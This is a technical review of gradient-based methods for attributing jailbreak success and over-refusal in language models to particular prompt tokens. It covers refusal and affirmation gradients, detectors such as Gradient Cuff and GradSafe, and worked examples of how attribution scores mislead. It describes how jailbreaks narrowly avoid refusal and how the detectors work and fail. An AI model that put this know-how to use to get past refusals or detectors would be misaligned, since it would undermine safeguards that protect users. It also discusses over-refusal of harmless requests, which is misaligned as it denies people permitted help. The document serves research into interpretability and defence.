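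This is direct evidence that the features can cause refusal, but it comes from three prompts that one researcher described as "very cherry-picked". He expected the method to work only near the border and to be sensitive to phrasing even there. The score predicts the effect of adding a feature. It doesn't show that the feature was active in the original prompt, so a high score for sexual content doesn't mean that the model had interpreted "hugging" sexually. Multiplying the score by the feature's activation would estimate what the feature already contributes, much as gradient times embedding does for a token.

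Summing over the tokens also discards the token ranking. If a feature scores +2 at "hugging" and −2 at "person", its total is zero, the same as for a feature that has no effect anywhere. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, criticise this pooling because it can't show where in the prompt to intervene. They keep a separate score for each position i and feature direction v:

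d(i, v) = (∇ᵢD · v) × ((h′ᵢ − hᵢ) · v)

D, the KL divergence, measures how far the model's first-token probabilities for the jailbreak are from those for the plain request, which the model refuses. ∇ᵢD is its gradient at position i. The second factor is the change along v from replacing the jailbreak's activation hᵢ with the matching activation h′ᵢ from the plain request. The replacement with the most negative d should do the most to restore the reply to the plain request.

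This measure needs a refused version of the same request, but no word list or refusal direction. Its positions also don't correspond exactly to prompt tokens, because by layer 5 attention has mixed information from earlier tokens into each position. A high score at "person" may therefore be partly due to "hugging".

### One gradient for the whole prompt

All these measures stand in for what the model eventually writes. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, work with complete replies instead. They sample N replies to a prompt, search each for phrases typical of refusals, and set Yⱼ to 1 if reply j contains one and to 0 otherwise. The estimated refusal loss is

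f(X) = 1 − (Y₁ + … + Y_N) / N

Despite its name, this is the share of replies that do not refuse. With three refusals in ten replies, it is 0.7.

Sampling replies and searching them for phrases are not differentiable operations, so backpropagation cannot supply the gradient. Hu and colleagues estimate it by moving the embeddings and sampling again. They draw M random vectors u₁ to u_M, each as long as one token embedding, and compute

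g = Σⱼ [f(X ⊕ μuⱼ) − f(X)] / μ × uⱼ

where μ is a small step size and ⊕ adds the same vector to every token's embedding. Because all the tokens move together, the result is a single vector for the prompt. Up to a constant factor, it estimates the sum of the individual token gradients, in which opposite effects can cancel.

The defence uses the length of this vector to detect jailbreaks. It first rejects any prompt for which f is below 0.5, meaning that most replies are refusals. It then rejects any remaining prompt whose gradient is longer than a threshold. The operator sets this threshold by running harmless queries and choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms, such as 5%. On Vicuna-7B-V1.5, the defence lowered the average success rate of six types of jailbreak from 76.7% to 25.7%.

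A large gradient norm means that small shifts in the embeddings can noticeably change how often the model refuses. Hu and colleagues found that malicious queries tend to have larger norms than harmless ones, which suggests that many successful jailbreaks only narrowly avoid refusal. But the norm doesn't identify which words helped them avoid it. Moving one embedding at a time could give a score for each token, but it would require many more replies. With N and M both at 10, the method generates 110 replies per prompt, and doing the same separately for each of 50 tokens would take 5,010.

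### Alarming words in harmless requests

Refusal gradients can also help to explain over-refusal, where a model turns down a harmless request, often because of an alarming word. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EVOREFUSE*, applied one to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their score for token t in an instruction x is

gₜ = |∂L(p(x), y_refuse) / ∂t|

where p(x) is the model's output distribution and L is the loss for a refusing reply, y_refuse, whose wording the formula leaves open. This belongs with the measures based on a refusing opening and, like the influence score, has no sign.

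Wu and colleagues took the three highest-scoring tokens from each instruction in two collections of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests, one of 582 and one of 3,000. Words such as "Manipulate", "Exploit" and "Fraud" ranked highest. In a request for a recipe for "a dangerous cake that could explode with flavor", "dangerous" and "explode" scored highest. They conclude that over-refusal comes mainly from shortcut learning, meaning the model reacts to surface cues and neglects the harmless context.

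The word lists are less surprising given how the collections were built. GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote seed instructions, and some of its prompts told it to add violent, prejudiced or otherwise sensitive words. The search then favoured the rewrites that Llama-3.1-8B refused most confidently. Alarming words were therefore bound to be common, because the requests were selected for whatever triggers refusals in this particular model. The attribution runs also used a system prompt that told the model to begin its reply to any unsafe instruction with "Sorry, I can't help with that." This makes refusals more frequent and the signal clearer, but the scores may differ without that prompt.

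For the cake request, Wu and colleagues also multiplied attention weights by their gradients, and found that the influence of "dangerous" and "explode" was concentrated in the first 15 layers. They infer that early layers are critical to the safety judgement. In Weng and colleagues' models, attention in the early layers carried information about harmfulness, but after tuning, a median of 64% of the MLP steps' push towards refusal came from the last quarter of the network. These results suggest a narrower reading, that the early influence of an alarming word may reflect the model recognising possible harm, while most of the push towards refusal comes later.

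Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by changing words in only three requests. They replaced "dangerous" with "bold" and "explode" with "burst" in the cake request, "overpower" with "impress" in a question about spicy food, and "bomb" with "fail" in a question about a school test. The model refused all three originals and answered the edited versions. This supports the claim that the highlighted words mattered in these cases. However, they changed two words at once in the cake request, so changing either one might have been enough, and they did not replace low-scoring words as a control. For the thousands of other requests in the two collections, the gradient is the only evidence that the top-ranked words caused the refusal.

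## Do affirmation and refusal gradients rank the same tokens?

If a model could begin its reply only with "Sure" or "Sorry", affirmation and refusal gradients would rank a prompt's tokens by influence score in the same order. Real models can begin with any word in their vocabulary, and most target replies are several words long, so the two rankings can differ. The algebra shows where the rankings can differ, but not how often they do on real jailbreaks.

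### With only two possible replies

Let D be the logit of "Sure" minus the logit of "Sorry", and let p be the probability of "Sure". If these are the only options, then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−D))

and the gradients at token i are

affirmation: ∂ log p / ∂xᵢ = (1 − p) × ∂D/∂xᵢ
refusal: ∂ log(1 − p) / ∂xᵢ = −p × ∂D/∂xᵢ

The affirmation and refusal gradients are both multiples of the same vector, ∂D/∂xᵢ, and each gradient's multiplier is the same for every token in the prompt. Sorting the tokens by the length of either gradient therefore gives the same ranking. Sorting by gradient times embedding gives opposite rankings for the two gradients, because whatever favours "Sure" counts equally against "Sorry".

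The two scores can differ greatly in size. At p = 0.98 the multipliers are 0.02 and −0.98, so the affirmation gradient is 49 times smaller than the refusal gradient. Raw scores aren't comparable between prompts either. A token with the same effect on D gets an affirmation score 25 times as high at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.98, so a single cut-off for all prompts would mostly select tokens from prompts on which the model was undecided.

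Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, report probabilities this extreme in Llama models, where the most likely first token can have a probability very close to 1 for both jailbreaks and harmless prompts. First-token confidence was usually higher on AutoDAN jailbreaks than on harmless prompts for Vicuna-7B, but usually lower for Llama-2-7B. If the most likely first token is also the target reply, raw scores for jailbreaks could be lower on Vicuna-7B and higher on Llama-2-7B, even if the tokens' effects on D were the same.

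Differentiating D itself removes the multiplier, although D can also respond weakly to a token for reasons inside the network.

### The rest of the vocabulary

With a full vocabulary, the gradient for a target word t is

∂ log P(t) / ∂xᵢ = Σₛ P(s) × (∂zₜ/∂xᵢ − ∂zₛ/∂xᵢ)

where z is a word's logit and s runs over the whole vocabulary. The gradient is thus an average of contrasts between the target and every other word, weighted by how likely the other words are. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, derives an equivalent formula for the gradient at a model's last layer.

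A small example shows how this can change the rankings. Suppose the first word of a model's response is "Sure" with probability 0.1, "Sorry" with probability 0.1 and "The" with probability 0.8. Three prompt tokens each affect the logit of one word, and each token's embedding has one dimension, so every gradient is a single number.

| Prompt token | Effect on the logits | Gradient for "Sure" | Gradient for "Sorry" | Gradient of D |
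|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | raises "Sure" at rate 2 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 2 |
| B | lowers "Sorry" at rate 2 | 0.2 | −1.8 | 2 |
| C | raises "The" at rate 2 | −1.6 | −1.6 | 0 |

The affirmation gradient ranks the tokens A, C, B by size, and the refusal gradient ranks them B, C, A. D is equally large for A and B and zero for C. But C might matter to the jailbreak, because it makes "Sorry" less likely and "The", a common opening for compliant replies, more likely.

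If we instead divide the whole vocabulary into refusing words and all other words, there are only two options again, so the earlier derivation holds exactly and the two rankings agree. The rankings in the table disagree because "Sure" is only a small part of what the model can output when it doesn't refuse. A longer list of complying words helps only if it covers what the model actually produces. The complying words that Weng and colleagues use for every model include "Here", "First" and "To" but not "The", so their contrast would also give C a score of zero.

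The rankings can differ even when the model is almost certain to say "Sure". The affirmation gradient contrasts "Sure" with each other possible first token, weighted by that token's probability. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.98, "Here" 0.015 and "Sorry" 0.005, three quarters of the weight falls on the contrast with "Here". Both words open a compliant reply, so that contrast is about phrasing. The refusal gradient puts 98% of its weight on the contrast between "Sorry" and "Sure". For a jailbreak that makes the model say "Sure", the refusal gradient may therefore be the better guide to what separates compliance from refusal.

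Experiments on grammar suggest that the choice of contrast affects which tokens rank highest in practice. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) scored input tokens by the gradient of the difference between two words' outputs, as one would for D. For the sentence "Can you stop the dog from", scores for "barking" alone usually gave most weight to the last word, "from". Contrasting "barking" with "crying" highlighted "dog", and contrasting it with "walking" highlighted "stop".

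They tested this more broadly on 12 types of sentence in which a grammatical rule identifies the relevant word, such as the noun that a pronoun must agree with. On GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive scores generally matched the relevant word better than scores for a single output word, which did not always beat random scores. The advantage tended to be larger when the relevant word was further from the end. These are much older models, and they may not have used the word that the grammatical rule identifies. Still, the result is a reason to score "Sure" in contrast with a refusal rather than alone.

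The algebra applies only to measures computed from the output probabilities. It does not relate the affirmation gradient to the gradient of a projection onto a refusal direction, so those two gradients could rank tokens differently even with only two possible replies.

### Target replies of several words

Because the log-probability of a sentence is a sum over its tokens, its gradient is a sum too:

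gᵢ = gᵢ⁽¹⁾ + gᵢ⁽²⁾ + … + gᵢ⁽ᴺ⁾

where gᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the gradient for the k-th token of the target reply.

Hu and colleagues use the target "Sure, I'd like to help you with this". Suppose a jailbreak gives "Sure" a probability of 0.98, but "like" has a probability of only 0.2 after "Sure, I'd" because "love" and "be happy to" would be just as natural. In the gradient, the alternatives to "Sure" then have a total weight of 0.02, and the alternatives to "like" a total of 0.8. A prompt token that affects the choice between "like" and its alternatives could therefore score 40 times as high as one that affects the choice between "Sure" and a refusal equally strongly. The highest-ranked tokens could be ones that set the tone of the conversation and have nothing to do with safety.

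This result is derived rather than measured, and it depends on the prompt. If "Sure" has a probability of only 0.01, the alternatives have a weight of 0.99, and the first word contributes much more. The same target sentence can therefore measure mostly compliance on one prompt and mostly phrasing on another.

There is reason to expect many later words of a reply to contribute little. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that if a model tends to continue a reply as it began, the next-token probabilities at late positions have small gradients. The proof concerns gradients with respect to the model's parameters, but gradients with respect to the prompt may also be small, because the prompt has little effect on the next word once the earlier words of the reply determine it. This would apply to "to" after "I'd like", but probably not to "like", because the words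 before it don't determine it.

Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that the length of the target matters. They put a short instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant", before each prompt and used gradient-based scores to measure how much it contributed to Vicuna-7B's reply. The instruction contributed more for harmless prompts than for jailbreaks. This difference was clearest for the first token of the reply and shrank when the scores were averaged over the first five or ten tokens. They weighted each reply token equally, whereas the gradient of a sentence gives more weight to uncertain words, so the difference could shrink more or less in a sentence gradient.

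The log-probability of a fixed refusal phrase also tracks actual refusals only roughly. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces refusals back to training examples, uses the log-probability of "I can't" in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, combining two versions of the phrase with different apostrophe characters. "I can't" covers about 88% of the refusals in a labelled set of 11,000 replies. But the phrase has a higher log-probability after a randomly chosen refused prompt than after a randomly chosen answered one only about 76% of the time.

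### Experiments on the target's wording

Labunets varied the refusing word while keeping the prompts the same. He took 80 harmful prompts that OLMo-2-1B-Instruct refuses with a reply beginning with "I", and paired each with a refusal drawn at random from a pool of 1 to 16 short phrases, all with different first words. He computed the gradient of the first-word loss for each pair and measured how much the directions of the 80 gradients varied. His measure, stable rank, is 1 when the gradients lie along one line and increases as they spread out.

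Stable rank generally rose with the number of phrases in the pool. The increase soon levelled off at the last layer, but values at layer 7 averaged about 2.3 times those at the last layer. The prompts and the model stayed the same, so the increase must come from the wording of the refusals. "Sorry" and "I" are therefore not interchangeable targets, even though both begin refusals. But the experiment covers one small model and uses gradients at internal activations instead of prompt embeddings. It also doesn't rank tokens, and a gradient can change direction without changing the order of the tokens' scores.

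In another experiment, Labunets measured how a small training step towards a given reply would change the model's activations. Steps towards the model's own refusals moved the activations along the refusal direction at layer 7. Steps towards harmful answers moved them the opposite way, and so did steps towards pseudorandom English words. This may be because, by the vocabulary formula, when the model is almost certain to begin with a refusing word, the gradient for any other word is mostly a contrast with that refusing word. On a prompt that the model refuses, the affirmation gradient may therefore depend little on whether the target is affirmative. This does not apply to a successful jailbreak, because the model is no longer likely to begin with the refusing word.

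The gradients depend on the prompt as well as the wording of the target. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test that paired 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts with the same 200 refusals. For the harmful prompts, the gradients with respect to the parameters of Llama-2-7B-Chat were low-rank, meaning they varied along relatively few directions. The comparison with harmless prompts indicated that the refusals alone did not account for this structure, so it comes partly from the combination of a harmful prompt and a refusing target.

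### Detectors that score whole prompts

No published study seems to have ranked the tokens of the same jailbreak prompts by both gradients and compared the lists. The closest comparison is a test of GradSafe, a detector of unsafe prompts that gives each prompt one score. GradSafe (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) pairs a prompt with the reply "Sure" and differentiates the loss with respect to the model's parameters instead of the prompt's embeddings. It divides the parameters into about 2.5 million rows and columns, then uses two safe and two unsafe reference prompts to select those where the unsafe prompts' gradients resemble one another but not the safe prompts' gradients. A new prompt's score is the average cosine similarity between its gradients and the unsafe reference gradients in the selected rows and columns.

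Xie and colleagues tried three replies with Llama-2-7B-Chat on XSTest, a collection of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and would be about 0.44 for random scores on this collection. The area was 0.936 for "Sure", 0.914 for "I'm Sorry" and 0.687 for "I".

The similar results for "Sure" and "I'm Sorry" fit the two-option derivation, in which changing the target from "Sure" to "Sorry" reverses and rescales the gradients of both prompts in a comparison, leaving their cosine similarity unchanged. But two detectors can perform equally well with quite different scores, so the similar results don't establish that the gradients themselves agree.

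The result for "I" is more surprising. Xie and colleagues call it a neutral reply, but Llama-2-7B-Chat begins almost all its refusals with that word. This may be because the model gives "I" such a high probability on unsafe prompts that the gradient consists of contrasts with a few unlikely alternatives. Such a gradient is small, but cosine similarity compares only its direction, which may be mostly noise.

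*Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) uses both targets. Its detector computes one similarity score for "Sure" and one for "Sorry", and flags a prompt only if both exceed their thresholds. When a prompt is flagged, the method forces the reply to begin with a refusal. The results below compare it with GradSafe on XSTest and on ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts. Recall is the share of unsafe prompts that the detector flags.

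| Benchmark | False positives, GradSafe | False positives, Gradient-Controlled Decoding | Recall, GradSafe | Recall, Gradient-Controlled Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 7.11% | 3.33% | 95.00% | 91.00% |
| ToxicChat | 1.55% | 2.54% | 66.39% | 72.67% |

The false-positive rates are shares of all prompts, including unsafe ones. As shares of only the safe prompts in XSTest, they are 12.8% and 6.0%. Chiniya and colleagues describe the results as averages over several model families, but the XSTest figures match those they report elsewhere for Llama-2-7B alone.

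The second target was supposed to reduce false alarms but did so only on XSTest. On ToxicChat, the new detector flagged more safe and more unsafe prompts, an increase Chiniya and colleagues attribute to a "broader detection space". Requiring a second score to pass can't by itself increase the number of flagged prompts, so the detector's thresholds or reference prompts must also have made a difference. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the "Sorry" gradient adds to the "Sure" gradient.

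Chiniya and colleagues also claim that using both targets makes the detector sensitive to the harmful part of a prompt. Their example is a question about how to whittle a knife to kill someone, which GradSafe missed and their detector flagged. But their detector also flagged the harmless question "How do I whittle a knife?", so the example is no evidence that it was responding to the words about killing.

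Even a perfect detector of this kind would not validate a ranking of tokens. The model applies the same parameters at every position, so a parameter gradient sums contributions from the whole prompt, and many different distributions of influence across the tokens could produce the same sum. The benchmarks also label only whole prompts as safe or unsafe, so a correct flag counts the same whichever tokens produced it.

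Jailbreaks can be detected without a gradient. Chen and colleagues' method adds a short instruction to the prompt, rescales the logits, and flags the prompt if the most likely first token has too low a probability. In their own tests, it separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts better than GradSafe in all 24 combinations of six models and four types of attack. Its score is a single probability, so it can't be used to identify which prompt tokens mattered.

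## Why can a high-scoring token be unnecessary, and a low-scoring one necessary?

A gradient score and a removal test can disagree even when both are correct. The score reflects how the output responds to tiny changes in a token's embedding, whereas removing or weakening the token moves that embedding far in one particular direction. The output may respond differently over that distance or in that direction, and the effect may also depend on which other tokens remain in the prompt.

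### The length of the gradient and the direction of the change

Recall that multiplying an embedding x by β changes the log-probability f of the affirmative reply by about −(1 − β) x · g, where g is the gradient at that token. The influence score, ‖g‖, only limits the size of this change, since |x · g| can be no larger than ‖x‖ × ‖g‖. Take three tokens that all have the embedding (1, 0), and halve each embedding in turn:

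| Gradient | Influence score | First-order change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 3 | 0 |
| (−2, 0) | 2 | +1.0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 |

Shrinking the top-ranked token has no effect. The next token has a negative x · g, so shrinking it makes the affirmative reply more likely. A defence that shrank these two tokens would therefore help the jailbreak, and only the lowest-ranked token is worth shrinking.

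In a real model, the limit can be very loose. LLaMA-2-7B's embeddings have 4,096 entries, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 1/64. If gradients pointed in directions unrelated to the embeddings, shrinking a token would typically produce about 1/64 of the change its score allows. Real gradients aren't random, so this figure is only a rough indication of how far the actual change can fall below the limit.

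Gradient times embedding accounts for direction, but only for shrinking the embedding. To first order, replacing x with another embedding x′ changes f by (x′ − x) · g. For the token with gradient (0, 3), a replacement at (1, −1) lowers the log-probability by an estimated 3, even though shrinking the same token does nothing. Neither formula covers deletion, because deleting a token also shifts every later token one position earlier.

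A steep slope may also extend over only a tiny distance. The function 0.01 × sin(1000x) has slopes of up to 10, but no change in x can change its value by more than 0.02. Deep networks have a related problem called *gradient shattering*, in which gradients fluctuate rapidly from one input to the next. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of scoring methods, notes that this problem gets worse with depth. A token can therefore score highly even if no sizeable edit to it has much effect.

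### A token that ranks first but never matters

An invented model with three tokens shows how badly a ranking can go wrong. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 if a token is present and 0 if it is removed. As before, D is the logit of a complying reply minus the logit of a refusing one, and the model complies if D is above 0. Suppose that

D = 6 tanh(2(s₁ + s₂)) + 2s₃ − 5

The tanh function rises steeply from 0 and then saturates, meaning it levels off at 1. Tokens 1 and 2 might belong to two phrases that establish the same fictional setting, so either phrase alone works nearly as well as both.

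With all three tokens present, D is about 3.0 and the model complies. The derivatives are about 0.016 for tokens 1 and 2, and 2 for token 3, so token 3 ranks first by a factor of more than 100. These are the values of D for every combination of tokens:

| | Token 3 present | Token 3 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens 1 and 2 both present | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Only one of them present | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Neither present | −3.0 | −5.0 |

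The model refuses only when tokens 1 and 2 are both missing, so the jailbreak needs at least one of them. Token 3 never changes the outcome. Removing one token at a time would not reveal this difference, because no single removal makes the model refuse.

Saturation can also give a necessary token a low score when no other token duplicates its effect, as in the earlier example of a function that levels off. If tokens 1 and 2 were merged into one, the derivative of D with respect to the merged token would be only about 0.03, but removing that token would lower D to −3.0.

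Token 3's score correctly predicts that removing the token lowers D by 2. The token is unnecessary because the model complies by a margin of 3, which is larger than that drop. Changing the constant in the formula from 5 to 7 reduces the margin to 1 without changing any derivative, and removing token 3 then causes a refusal. The gradient contains no information about the margin, so two prompts with identical scores can depend on different tokens.

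Nguyen and colleagues give one reason to use integrated gradients: gradients weaken when a model is confident. But the probability factor described earlier weakens every token's gradient by the same proportion, so it doesn't change the ranking. The tanh term does change it, because it suppresses only the gradients of tokens 1 and 2.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients repair the ranking in this example. Starting from a baseline with all three tokens at 0 and raising them together, the score for token 1 is

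∫₀¹ 12 sech²(4α) dα = 3 tanh(4) ≈ 3.0

where 12 sech²(4α) is the derivative of D with respect to s₁ at the point α along the path. Token 2 also scores 3.0 and token 3 scores 2.0. The scores add up to 8.0, the difference between D with all the tokens and D with none.

Software approximates the integral by sampling the gradient at a few points, and the repair can fail if there are too few. Token 3 has the larger gradient along the last 61% of the path, so most evenly spaced samples fall where tokens 1 and 2 look unimportant. With five samples, each taken at the end of its step, tokens 1 and 2 score 1.8 each and token 3 is first again. With 20 such samples, they score 2.7 each. Five samples taken at the middle of each step give 3.0. Nguyen and colleagues used five steps in their language-model experiments, so the number and placement of samples could affect their rankings. This error can be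 detected by adding up the scores, which should equal the total change in D. With five samples taken at the ends of the steps, they add up to 5.6 instead of 8.0.

The choice of baseline matters even when the integral is computed exactly. Suppose the baseline replaces each token with a filler that has half the original's effect, so that every s starts at 0.5. The tanh term is already nearly flat there, so the scores become 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0, and token 3 ranks first again. In text, there is no obvious way to represent an absent token. Nguyen and colleagues allow either zeros or the embedding of a mask token as the baseline, and the two may give different rankings.

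The scores also depend on the path. If token 1 is added before token 2, token 1 scores 5.8 and token 2 scores 0.2, whereas the straight line gives them equal scores. *EAP-GP* (2025), which scores connections inside language models, found that even the straight line can run mostly through flat regions. It therefore uses the model's gradients to choose each step of the path. This may avoid the flat regions, but the scores then depend on how that path is built.

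No choice of steps can resolve how the tokens interact. Consider a different model:

D = 6s₁s₂ + 2s₃ − 5

Here D is again 3.0 with all the tokens and −5.0 with none, and integrated gradients from zero again give 3.0, 3.0 and 2.0. But removing token 1 alone now lowers D to −3.0. Integrated gradients therefore give the same scores for a model in which tokens 1 and 2 can replace each other and for one in which each is necessary. The plain gradient happens to distinguish these two models, giving token 1 a score of 6 in the new one and 0.016 in the old.

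Scoring tokens 1 and 2 as a group avoids having to divide credit between them. The group gets 6.0 in both models, which matches the fall in D when both tokens are removed. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows theoretically that scores for individual features fail even on simple functions with a single group of correlated features, but that group scores can succeed. To use group scores on a jailbreak, one would first have to work out which tokens belong together.

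### Proofs about what the scores can imply

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this ambiguity in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their main theorem covers scores that are complete, meaning they add up to the total change from the baseline, and linear. With linear scores, if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients meet both conditions, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the others.

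They treat the use of such scores as a hypothesis test. Someone sees only the scores and must decide between two claims about the model, for example that increasing a feature raises the output or that it lowers it. The test's sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which it gets each kind of case right, taken for the worst model of that kind. For any rule based on the scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

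which is no better than tossing a coin.

A function of one variable shows why. Its integrated gradient is f(x) minus f at the baseline, whatever the function does in between. One function might rise steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at x. Another might start at 0, rise to 2, and be falling when it reaches 1 at x. Both get a score of +1, but a small increase in x raises the first and lowers the second. In the general proof, Bilodeau and colleagues fix the function's behaviour near x and change it further away to give the score any value they like.

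We can learn little about a particular trained model from a worst-case theorem, so Bilodeau and colleagues also look at averages. For a family of simple polynomials with a random coefficient, the sign of the score disagreed with the sign of the slope at x more than a quarter of the time. They also trained ten small networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They then used the scores to infer whether increasing a feature raised the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost all of these tests. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tables but were also near chance on the images. These results make the theorem harder to dismiss, although a pixel in a small image classifier is a poor stand-in for a token in a language model.

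Whether the theorem applies to a jailbreak depends on the edit, because the theorem requires a baseline outside the range of changes being considered. If the baseline is zero, shrinking an embedding to 30% of its length meets this condition, but shrinking it to zero does not, because the edit then ends at the baseline. With only one token, integrated gradients would give the exact effect of shrinking it to zero. With several, they can still fail, as the two invented models with scores of 3.0, 3.0 and 2.0 show.

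The theorem doesn't apply to the influence score because the score isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient reliably separates sensitive from insensitive features if the changes are small enough, but shrinking an embedding by 70% is probably too large a change.

They recommend running the model on altered inputs. This can take many runs when the alterations can be anything within a range. In one of their examples, with ten features, it takes about 20,000 runs to detect a small effect more than 90% of the time without false alarms. Testing one specific edit to each token takes far fewer runs.

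### Effects that gradients miss inside the model

Gradient estimates can miss internal components of a language model that have a large effect on its output. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) studied gradient approximations to activation patching, which replaces one internal activation with its value from another prompt and measures how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates that change by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient. In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, the paper found two kinds of false negative, in which a component's measured effect is large but its estimated effect is small.

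Saturated attention can give a necessary token a low score. A model computes its attention weights with the softmax function, which turns raw attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1. When a weight is close to 0 or 1, small changes in the raw scores barely affect it, although a large change could affect it a lot. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recalculating the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

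The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.00 directly but lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, that part becomes −0.99 and the estimated total falls to 0.01, a tenth of the true effect. Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates, so that a cancellation in one layer can't make every estimate small. A token's gradient passes through the same attention steps and layers, so both problems can also affect prompt rankings.

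Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates to choose candidates, then patching the top ones to check them. This exposes false positives but not false negatives, so they also patch random subsets of the remaining components to bound how large a missed effect could be. The statistics assume that the effects of different components roughly add up, which may not hold when components are redundant.

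Removing random subsets of tokens can still reveal a redundant pair if the subsets are large enough. In the three-token example with the tanh term, if each token is removed with probability 0.5, the differences between the average D with and without each token are 3.0, 3.0 and 2.0. This ranks tokens 1 and 2, which are jointly necessary, first. If the probability is only 0.1, tokens 1 and 2 are rarely missing together, and the differences become 0.8, 0.8 and 2.0.

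Attention by itself produces this kind of redundancy. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three positions that have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Suppressing the attention to either of the first two positions shifts its weight to the other, and the output stays at 1. Suppressing both leaves only the third position, and the output drops to 0.

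The gradient misses this as well. If aⱼ is the raw attention score of position j, sⱼ is its weight after the softmax, and gⱼ is the rate at which the output z changes with that weight, then

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

When all the positions with substantial weight carry the same information, the differences gⱼ − gₖ are close to zero, and so is the gradient. Edin and colleagues report this in all the models and inputs they examined. They compare it to a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot the same prisoner. Stopping only one of them would not save the prisoner, so testing them one at a time suggests that neither is responsible.

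The same example can also give an unnecessary token a high score. A token's embedding affects both how much attention the token receives and the value it carries. The output has a slope of 0.5 with respect to the value at the first position, so the token there might rank high. Deleting it would shift all the attention to the second position and leave the output at 1. Other parts of a model can also compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that when researchers disable an attention head (one of the parallel units within an attention step), later components often make up for some of its direct effect.

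Edin and colleagues propose a gradient that approximates the effect of changing several positions at once. During the backward pass, they recalculate the softmax with flatter weights. If the weights in the example became 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the gradient for the first position would rise from 0 to 0.4 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.08. They report that this works better than existing gradient methods for finding important internal connections and for scoring input tokens.

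But Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, checked this method's scores against the effects of patching one component at a time and found them significantly less accurate than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. These findings are compatible because components can matter together but not individually. In the three-token example, tokens 1 and 2 matter a great deal as a pair and very little singly, so a score that is right about the pair will look wrong when each token is tested alone. A report of a ranking therefore needs to specify whether the ranking is meant to predict the effects of single tokens or of tokens in combination.

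### Does curvature help?

If the slope at the prompt is misleading, a natural improvement is to include the curvature, which is how fast the slope itself changes. Zhang and Wang add it to attribution patching. For a change δ in an activation, their estimate is

Δ ≈ g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. They found that most of the curvature comes from how the rest of the network responds, and that the curvature of the patched component alone hardly predicts it. The correction reduced the error in 13 of 14 combinations of model and task. In the other, where Pythia-410M had to work out which of two names completes a sentence, the change was too large for the formula and the error rose from 22% to 47%. Splitting the change into five smaller steps brought it down to 18%.

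A single correction wouldn't fix the estimate in the three-token example. Where the tanh curve is flat, its curvature is also tiny, so the formula predicts that removing tokens 1 and 2 together would lower D by 0.16, while the true fall is 6.0.

Zhang and Wang use curvature to detect unreliable estimates. They divide the second-order term by the first-order estimate and treat the estimate as suspect if the ratio's absolute value exceeds 0.3. In this example, the ratio is 2.0 for removing token 1 and 0 for removing token 3, so the test flags exactly the tokens whose gradients are misleading. On Pythia-410M, it flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, although only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

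Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, use curvature to score prompt tokens directly. They argue that a token with zero gradient can still have a large effect, and that second derivatives remain informative in that case. Second derivatives are informative at a peak, where the slope is zero but the output falls on both sides. They are much less informative where the function is flat, as in one of the paper's own examples, log(1 + eᶻ) at very negative z. At z = −5, the slope and the curvature are both about 0.007. Increasing z by 10 raises the function by 5.0, but an estimate from the slope and curvature gives a rise of only 0.4.

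The HETA score for token i is

Mᵢ × (0.5 Sᵢ + 0.5 Iᵢ)

with the weights Pramanik and colleagues used. Mᵢ measures how much attention-weighted information flows from the token to the position where the model makes its prediction. Sᵢ is an estimate of the curvature of the target's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding. Iᵢ is the change in the model's predicted probabilities when the token is masked, measured as a KL divergence. The curvature term covers each token separately and omits the cross-terms between tokens, which would show that one token's effect depends on another.

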